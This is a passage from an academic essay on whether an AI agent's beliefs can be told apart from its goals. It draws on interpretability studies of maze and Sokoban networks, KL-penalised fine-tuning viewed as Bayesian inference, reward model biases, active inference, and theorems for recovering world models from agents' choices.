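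The evidence supports the claim that the channels carry a location. A location is closer to a belief than to a final goal, but the evidence doesn't show that the network distinguishes "the cheese is there" from "go there".

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Later researchers studied networks with memory. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays the game well although its designers gave it no world model. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.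 These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before acting.

The researchers then tried to change these plans. They built levels with a short solution and a long one, which differed in the player's route in some levels and in a box's route in others. They edited the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as ones the player would never use, and to mark the first step of the long route with the right direction. An edit counted as a success if the network solved the level the long way. As a control, they made edits of similar size based on untrained probes.

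| Layer edited | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After every successful edit, the player still got all the boxes onto targets, so the edit changed its means but not its end. The kind of state the edit changed is less clear. Marking a square as one the player will never use could amount to a false belief that the short route doesn't work, or to an intention to go the other way, which is neither a belief about the puzzle nor a final goal.

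Because this network has memory, researchers could make an edit once and see whether the network corrects it. Bush and colleagues instead repeated the "never" edit at every step. They also found that the unedited network revises its plans, for instance when a route turns out to be blocked.

Other studies also conclude that these networks plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found similar plans, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) worked out much of how the networks build them. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) decoded plans from larger networks. A two-layer network started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but caught up over the following steps and solved nearly as many puzzles.

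Finding a plan is easier than finding the goal it serves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of Bush's coauthors, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that he hoped to learn how small networks represent long-term wants and then look for "want machinery" in the largest language models.

### What reading the code leaves open

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can give the agent any input and see what it does. With white-box access, we can also follow its code step by step. With structured white-box access, we also have labels marking which parts of the code are its beliefs, preferences and so on. Mini and colleagues had white-box access to the maze network. They had to supply labels such as "cheese-tracking" themselves, whereas AlphaZero's engineers had named its parts when they designed it.

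Even complete knowledge of an agent's behavior doesn't determine which program it runs, and complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine how to label its parts. Suppose a diagram of an agent shows observations going into two boxes, both of which feed into a third box that selects actions. We could label the first two boxes "beliefs" and "preferences", but the diagram would look the same with the labels swapped. We could even shrink both boxes until they only pass information along, and count everything else as part of the action selector.

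Armstrong concludes that we need assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption would make channel 55 a belief, since it changes whenever the cheese moves. But no single assumption of this kind is reliable. The rats' liking for salt changed overnight, and a belief held with complete certainty may never change. Armstrong therefore proposes combining many assumptions, including ordinary judgments about people, such as that shouting and a red face signal anger. He hopes that only one way of labeling the parts will eventually fit, but accepts that human beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled for this to work.

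One reply is that a part's causal role can determine its label. We can swap the labels in Armstrong's diagram only because the diagram leaves out what the boxes do. A thermostat's dial and thermometer both feed into the switch, but only the thermometer responds to the temperature of the room. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and treats whether an AI system has them as a largely empirical question.

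This reply is right that the labels aren't arbitrary, but it relies on a definition of belief that isn't in the code, and Armstrong would count that definition as one of his assumptions. Also, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes, many philosophers who define beliefs and desires by what they dispose an agent to do think that neither can be specified without the other. If so, we can't call channel 55 a belief about the cheese without also finding a desire for cheese, perhaps in the later layers that turn the cheese's location into movement.

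There may be no such part. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal suggested that an agent's preferences could be a function of all its parameters, which onlookers compute but the agent does not. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. The formula that predicts whether the mouse will go for the cheese might be an example. It looks like a description of the mouse's preferences, but one of the researchers did not strongly believe that the network uses even the most predictive of the three distances in exactly that form.

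Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found preferences of this kind in a larger set of maze agents. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colors, then let them choose between pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. They gave each object a single score for each agent. For 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from an early stage of training also persisted after the agents learned to fetch something else.

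These scores behave much like utilities, but the experiment didn't test whether anything inside the agents stores them. The scores also don't separate utilities from beliefs. An agent trained to fetch red crosses might go to a green cross because it values crosses, or because it mistakes the green cross for a red one. If no part of an agent corresponds to its preferences, it has no correct split into beliefs and goals in the causal sense.

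### Reading attitudes from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research program for finding what AI systems believe and want by examining their internal workings. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers stresses that we need to know the attitude as well as the proposition, since an AI system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one as its goal.

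The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The idea develops a problem that David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, which nobody has for a person.

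Chalmers draws on two kinds of principle from the philosophy of mind. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what it causes. For example, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

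Both readings of the edited mouse satisfy this use principle. On the first, the mouse wants cheese and believes it is at the chosen square, so walking there would satisfy its desire if its belief were true. On the second, the mouse still believes the cheese is where the picture shows it, but wants to be at the chosen square, so walking there satisfies its desire. The information principle helps more, because channel 55 correlates with the cheese's location and we can therefore tell what it represents. But we still don't know whether the network treats that location as a fact or as a target.

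Chalmers finds that current methods have a similar gap:

- Causal tracing finds the activity responsible for a particular answer. Researchers have used it to edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. The edit affects more than one kind of answer, as a change of belief should, but it is fragile. When asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, the model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. As it stands, the method doesn't apply to goals.
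- Probes can detect which squares of an Othello board hold black or white pieces, and editing a piece changes the network's moves to suit. To train such a probe, researchers need to know the true state of the board. They have no equivalent record of what a network wants.
- Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It isn't clear that they also find attitudes such as goals.
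- A model's written reasoning can state its goals outright, but it is often an inaccurate account of what produced the model's answer.

Chalmers expects the program to take decades. In the meantime, a map of an agent's beliefs can be useful even without separately identifying its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a grid toward a goal square. They used probes to recover a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal. They then compared its moves with this map as well as with the real grid, and found that the moves were broadly consistent with the map. If a wrong turn makes sense on the agent's map, it is probably due to a false belief rather than a different goal.

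In the same study, some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. We couldn't tell from a map of where the model thought things were whether it valued keys for their own sake or expected the key to be useful.

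## A fine-tuned language model, where prior and reward trade off

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune this original model with rewards for answers that people like. The assistant's answers depend on the original model and the reward in combination, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The two stages therefore don't settle where the assistant's beliefs and goals come from, even though the beliefs might seem to come from the original model and the goals from the reward.

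### How the penalty combines a model with a reward

The rewards usually come from a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula, in which people prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

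If fine-tuning only maximized the score, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they list studies in which models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent. Developers therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of answer y, π(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

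Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. β sets how much reward the new model must gain to offset a given divergence from the original.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

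β ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero only when they are equal, so π* is the best policy. Under π*, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The original model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2, because many people get this wrong, and the reward for "Canberra" is higher by β ln 4. This extra reward multiplies Canberra's weight by 4, from 0.2 to 0.8, which matches Sydney's, so after fine-tuning each answer has a probability of 0.5. An original model that gave each answer 0.5, fine-tuned with equal rewards for both, would have the same final probabilities.

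The same trade is possible for any question. One can replace π₀ with another original model π₀′ that gives some probability to all the same answers, and add β ln[π₀(y)/π₀′(y)] to the reward. The exponential turns the added term into a factor of π₀(y)/π₀′(y), which cancels the change of model. In the example, switching to the original model with equal probabilities adds β ln 1.6 to the reward for "Sydney" and β ln 0.4 to the reward for "Canberra", which exactly removes Canberra's reward advantage. This is similar to rescaling an agent's probabilities and utilities, except that the adjustment is added instead of multiplied because the reward is in an exponent.

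The trade also leaves the course of training unchanged. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the standard method merges the reward and the penalty into a single number, r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. This number stays the same when the trade changes r and π₀ together. One run could therefore have a fact about Australia in its reward, while another had it in the model that defines the penalty. If both runs started from the same weights (the numbers that make up a network) and sampled the same answers, they would still make the same updates at every step.

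### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum using Bayes's rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. They argue that this explains the method's success better than reward maximization does. Training on reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that only bring a model closer to a target distribution work about as well as training on reward with the penalty. They call their proposal preliminary and say it doesn't yet explain some regularities, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

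Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the reward is evidence about a fact. The original model's 0.8 for "Sydney" is a prediction of what people write, and a model could make that prediction while representing that Canberra is the capital. Rafailov and colleagues similarly point out that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people share, but not to repeat it half the time. The prior and the posterior are both distributions over what to write, and a reward for rhyming would enter the formula in the same way as a reward for naming the right city.

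Real training also may not reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original, but expresses doubt that the Bayesian result strictly holds when developers stop early instead. The exact trade-off between prior and reward therefore describes the objective's optimum, and may be only a rough guide to what a given assistant learned from each.

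### The reward implied by a pair of models

Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward, r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Because Z is the same for every answer to a question, anyone who has the original and final models can work out how much more reward one answer earned than another. Rafailov and colleagues use this in direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the rewards it implies match people's choices between answers. They prove that, for a given original model, the first term of the formula can express any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the question.

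Inferring the rewards from the final model requires knowing the original model. If the final model gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 each and the original gave them 0.8 and 0.2, then "Canberra" earned β ln 4 more reward than "Sydney". If the original also gave them 0.5 each, they earned the same reward. The inference also requires knowing β, since doubling β doubles every implied reward.

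The formula applies whether or not the training took place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can count as a reward-tuned version of any other. They worked out which reward would turn a small version of Google's Gemma 2 into a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" When they gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to produce, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of 85,517 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes. The implied reward is a useful way to describe how the two families differ, even though nobody made Llama by training Gemma on that reward.

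Some researchers derive a reward without a separate starting model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, for a model trained only to copy demonstrations, the logarithm of each token's probability equals a task reward plus a difference in potentials. The potentials cancel over the whole text, as they did in the corridor. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar proof that a model's raw outputs are the best possible Q-values for a certain reward, assuming that the training text came from nearly optimal experts. Under that assumption, the common mistake of answering "Sydney" to the question about Australia would be treated as correct, and the derived reward would favor it.

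### When only the final weights remain

Developers who still have the original model and the reward can show that the two histories in the Australian example differ. If they repeat the training with the same rewards but double β, Canberra's higher reward multiplies its odds by 2 instead of 4. The model that started at 0.8 and 0.2 then ends at about 0.67 and 0.33, while the model that started at 0.5 and 0.5 stays there.

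Suppose both histories produced exactly the same final weights, and the developers deleted everything else. The two assistants would respond identically to every question and to any further training. On the causal reading, their different histories would no longer explain anything. On the interpretive reading, history could still count, as it did for April and Autumn. We could reasonably say that one assistant learned about Canberra from its reward, but, as with the walk through the park, that would be a fact only about where the knowledge came from.

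The training history also contains more than one stage that could serve as the prior. The original model in direct preference optimization is usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists further stages that developers have added in recent years, including character training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The implied reward includes everything the demonstrations taught if it is measured from the first network trained on raw text, but only the most recent changes if it is measured from the start of the last stage. A complete training record would rule out imaginary histories such as Gemma's transformation into Llama, but someone would still have to choose which real stage to treat as the prior.

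In practice, different training histories rarely produce identical weights, so an assistant might retain traces of how it learned something. Finding them would require looking inside the network, as researchers did when they edited the maze-solving mouse's network. But a trace of where knowledge came from would not show whether the assistant now uses it as a belief or a goal.

### What reward models have learned

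Reward models are the part of the process that most resembles a store of goals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Models with similar training often ranked words very differently. The models generally overrated common words, and they gave low scores to some words for groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content. If so, the models may have learned that such words often appear in offensive text and scored the words themselves low as a result.

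Developers usually build a reward model by giving a language model a new output and training it further, so the reward model can inherit much of what the language model learned. Christian and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built from Llama and Gemma on 54 versions of the same question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models already showed the same difference.

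To see whether more training would remove the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs of answers. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, then leveled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still had a striking gap, but that team used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may have preserved its biases too.

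The language models assigned different probabilities to "success" and "friends" as the next word. In the reward models built from them, this became a difference in how good each word scored as an answer. Some of what looks like a reward model's system of values can therefore come from the original language model.

The reward can also supply facts. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to give a meaningful score after each token, rather than only at the end as ordinary ones do. One of these models scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. Its score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as the remaining numbers turned out to be correct. A score that drops at the error depends on arithmetic facts as well as on a preference for correct answers.

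These running scores are value functions, since Nikulkov trained each one to predict the final score from the answer so far, and they depend partly on how the writer is likely to continue. With the largest model, accuracy at picking the better answer from the first halves alone rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. A model that used the implied reward of direct preference optimization was only 82.6% accurate on complete answers. The theorem that this form can express any reward doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one.

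How much general knowledge of the world a reward model has is harder to determine. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this with sets of four answers, only one of them accurate. It used both ordinary answers and answers from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. One AI model judged the accuracy of each answer and a second checked the result, and about 30% of the items were discarded because the two disagreed. Reward models were worse at spotting natural mistakes than planted ones, so some of their apparent knowledge may be a skill at noticing planted errors.

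Other developers deliberately put factual knowledge into the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a "truthfulness reward model" on claims that a language model made and researchers verified. The reward model gives higher scores to claims that the language model is likely to know reliably. This reward contains information about both the world and what the learner knows, much as the novelty reward contained information about the bird's poor memory. If Australia moved its capital, a reward for saying "Canberra" would be out of date, unlike a reward for accuracy. By the criterion that separated the map from the goal in the corridor, the score for "Canberra" therefore contains knowledge, even though the learner receives it as part of a single number.

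### Estimates of success inside the model

Language models also seem to carry estimates of how well they are doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. The probes worked about as well when limited to less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and the researchers call these value neurons. Some of this information was present before the model began its answer.

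They then set the top 1% of these numbers to zero in one early layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy fell steeply on reasoning tests but hardly changed on tests of factual recall.

| Test | Kind of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
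| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing a random 1% of the same layer left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the numbers they zeroed may overlap with ones that are unusually large and so matter for many purposes. The size of the effect makes this worry more serious, because a student who lost only their sense of whether a solution was going well might give up too early or persist too long, but could still do arithmetic.

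Even if the value neurons do what their name suggests, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will be right, and that forecast would be just as useful to a model whose goal was to give wrong answers. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the training program, rather than the model, uses such a forecast. The program learns to predict reward from the model's internal activity, then reinforces answers according to how much their reward exceeds the prediction. So a signal can serve as a value estimate in training without the model using it to decide what to write.

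Xu and colleagues also found that value neurons overlapped more than expected by chance between two models fine-tuned separately from the same original. This is some evidence that a model's weights retain traces of the model it came from, but these traces show where the forecast is stored, not which parts came from a prior and which from a reward.

### Goals written as probabilities

If a reward can be absorbed into a prior, perhaps goals are just another kind of probability. John Wentworth's essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* shows how to write any utility function over a finite set of outcomes as a second probability model. For any positive number α, let

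P₂(x) = exp(α · u(x)) / Σ exp(α · u(x′)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x′. The logarithm of P₂(x) is α · u(x) minus a constant, so an agent that maximizes the expected value of ln P₂ makes the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility. Wentworth explains the idea with data compression, in which likelier outcomes get shorter codes. Someone who turns a pile of lumber into a house makes the world easier to describe in a code designed for worlds with houses.

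Unlike a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, this doesn't change the agent's own probabilities but adds a second set, P₂, which doesn't behave like beliefs. If one outcome has a utility of 1 and another has 0, P₂ gives the better outcome a probability of 0.73 when α is 1 and 0.95 when α is 3, but the agent's choices are the same either way. An agent that believed the better outcome was 95% likely would bet differently from one that believed it was 73% likely.

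Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives such a distribution a central place. In Levine's version, an agent has a goal distribution g over what it will observe, and it chooses a policy that makes

Σ E[−ln g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

as small as possible. The first sum, over time steps t, is how surprising the expected observations xₜ would be according to g. The second is how much the agent expects those observations to tell it about hidden states zₜ. Without the second sum, this is ordinary expected utility with ln g as the utility. With it, the scale of ln g matters, because it settles how much comfort the agent will give up for information.

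For example, suppose g assigns a probability of 0.99 to a person feeling warm and 0.01 to feeling cold. The person predicts a 90% chance of feeling warm with a coat and 20% without one. Ignoring information, the average surprise is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 4.61 ≈ 0.47 with the coat and 3.69 without it, so they put on the coat.

Some proponents conclude that beliefs and desires are no longer distinct. *Hierarchical Active Inference* says that an outcome's value is "absorbed into" prior beliefs. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote a stronger claim, that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also argues that the distinction is unnecessary, and traces desires to innate predictions that an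 animal will be in the states typical of its kind.

Yon and colleagues object that one prediction can't serve as both a belief and a goal. To reach for a mug, someone would have to keep predicting that their hand is already on it, despite sensory evidence that it isn't. The more weight the brain gives the prediction, the less it can give the evidence. But people can watch their hand as it moves and correct its path if something knocks it aside, so they must also represent where it actually is. People with addictions can likewise feel a strong urge to take a drug they expect not to enjoy.

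Other proponents keep beliefs and desires apart. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), identify beliefs with the agent's probabilities for hidden states and desires with its prior preferences over observations. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) accept that the mathematics has no term called desire, but point to terms that play that role. They simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, which answers an old worry that an agent trying to avoid surprise would stay in the most predictable place.

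The person with the coat shows why this reply is better. If they learn that the coat has a hole, they should lower their 90% prediction of being warm, but they have no reason to lower the 0.99 that g assigns to it. If they go out and feel cold, they should conclude that it is cold, and g should still favor being warm. Both numbers are probabilities, but the agent uses its predictions to weight the outcomes and g to score them, so exchanging the two would change the average surprise with the coat from 0.47 to about 0.13.

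Preferences in active inference can still change. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that preferences linked to survival are probably hardwired, while goals that depend on circumstances may not be. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes ways an agent can learn its preferences, including from an expert. An agent that learns from an expert might revise g when the expert chooses to stay cold, but not just because the agent itself gets cold. If it treats the expert's choices as evidence of what is worth wanting, its preference is also an estimate, like the household robot's view of tea.

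## Recovering a world model from an agent that accepts many goals

Users can tell a chat assistant what to do, which nobody could do with the rats or the maze-solving mouse. Being able to set an agent's goals offers another way to find its beliefs. If an observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing and changes that goal many times, whatever stays the same in its behavior is a candidate for what it believes.

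Passengers set a taxi driver's goals. If the driver avoids a certain bridge on the way to the airport, the station and the hospital, the driver probably thinks the bridge is slow. But the driver might instead be afraid of heights, so a pattern that holds across many goals suggests a belief without proving it.

### Two treatments and a switching point

Levine describes a medical agent that chooses between two treatments and aims to cure as many patients as it can. A hidden variable, such as a gene, decides which treatment works. Suppose treatment A works only in carriers of the gene and cures a fraction a of them, while treatment B works only in non-carriers and cures a fraction b of them. Researchers send the agent groups of patients in which a fraction α carry the gene, and tell it α each time. A then cures αa of the group and B cures (1 − α)b, so as α rises, the agent should switch from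 B to A when

αa = (1 − α)b.

If the agent switches at α = 0.4, it must think that a is 1.5 times b. The observer has learned this about the agent's estimates of the treatments' effects just by watching it choose.

The calculation also uses the agent's utilities. Suppose A has fewer side effects, and the agent values a cure by A twice as much as a cure by B. The same switch at 0.4 now means 2 · 0.4a = 0.6b, so the agent thinks a is only 0.75 times b. This is rescaling again, and the observer can rule it out only by knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

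*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned this method into a general theorem. It assumes the observer knows the agent's utility function and the agent responds well to a wide range of changes in its environment. By mixing these changes in different proportions and finding where the agent's decision switches, the observer can recover the causes and effects that bear on the agent's utility. If the agent always decides optimally, the recovered model is exact, except in rare cases where the numbers happen to cancel. If its decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers only tasks like labeling a picture, where the decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its success.

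Levine uses a thermostat to explain why adapting to such changes takes knowledge. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep cooling a cold room, because it has no model of what its output does.

### Ten pushes on a sticky door

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. This time the environment stays the same and the goal changes. They make four assumptions:

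- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time.
- The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose at random.
- It accepts goals made of steps to achieve in order, and goals that offer alternatives, such as "do this or that". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative.
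- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a robot thinks a sticky door is to open when it pushes. The recovery procedure goes as follows:

1. The observer picks a number of pushes, say ten, and a number k.
2. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times.
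3. The observer notes which arm the robot raises, which shows which alternative it is pursuing.
4. The observer repeats this with larger values of k until the robot switches from its right arm to its left.

If the door opens on 70% of pushes and the robot knows this, it will choose as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
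| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The robot switches at 7, the median number of openings. The algorithm subtracts one half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Any chance from about 0.65 to 0.74 would have produced the same switch. More pushes give a finer estimate; with 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer can recover a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

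Even an imperfect robot must switch at 7 if its chance of success never falls more than 20% short of the best possible, because raising the wrong arm at 6 or 7 would leave it more than 20% short. If it can fall up to 50% short, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

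Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since each push adds two steps and raising an arm adds one. For a perfect robot and a door that opens 70% of the time, the bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. A robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound at depth 2,001 as the perfect robot has at depth 201. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it does this well on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible.

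Goals that concern only the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities. To pursue such a goal perfectly, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it. If all its actions are equally likely to achieve the goal, any choice is optimal, whether success is certain or almost impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan, but the procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

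| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The procedure still worked well for experienced agents, because they did well on average. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. An agent with only 500 steps of experience has many false beliefs about its environment, and the procedure recovers those.

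The theorem is about the real environment, since it assumes that the agent succeeds there. Richens and colleagues point out that the same proof recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that its choices are good according to that model. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens 40% of the time would switch at four in ten pushes. To separate beliefs from utilities, we need this second version, because it describes what the agent believes, true or not.

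*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and agents that can't fully see their state. The proof requires these agents to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Otherwise a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also notes that an agent that can't fully see its state may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If its goals concern only what it observes, it may not need to know how the underlying environment works.

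### Varying the environment to find the reward

The opposite procedure keeps the agent's goal fixed and varies its environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It might also value another square, y, and choose a path through y when that path is just as short. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, then y must be worth something to it.

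An experimenter who can build any environment can measure every reward to any desired accuracy. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates in each experiment. In each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If the agent switches to the gamble once that probability exceeds 0.3, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Seven rounds of halving the range narrow each value to within 0.01, and a single environment can test all the states at once.

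Two ambiguities remain. The units and zero point of the reward are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. And an agent that doesn't care about anything can behave in any way, so it could pass for an agent with goals.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the same ambiguity affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the tea-serving robot, when it uses only one environment.

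These procedures each hold something different fixed.

| Theorem | What the observer must know | What varies | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | The agent's utility function | The environment | The causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | The goal the agent is pursuing | The goal | The world model |
| Amin and Singh | How each environment works, and that the agent knows this too | The environment | The reward function |

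If the observer's assumptions are wrong, its conclusion will be wrong too. Suppose an agent values a state at 0.3 but thinks gambles pay off half as often as they really do. It will choose a gamble over that state only when the real probability of reaching the best state is above 0.6, so an observer who assumes the agent knows the odds will conclude that the agent values the state at 0.6.

Recovering beliefs and goals together is harder because each procedure requires the other's result. In the example of the two treatments, a switch at α = 0.4 shows only that the product of a and the value of a cure by A is 1.5 times the product of b and the value of a cure by B. Testing more settings of α won't separate the treatments' effects from the values of the cures.

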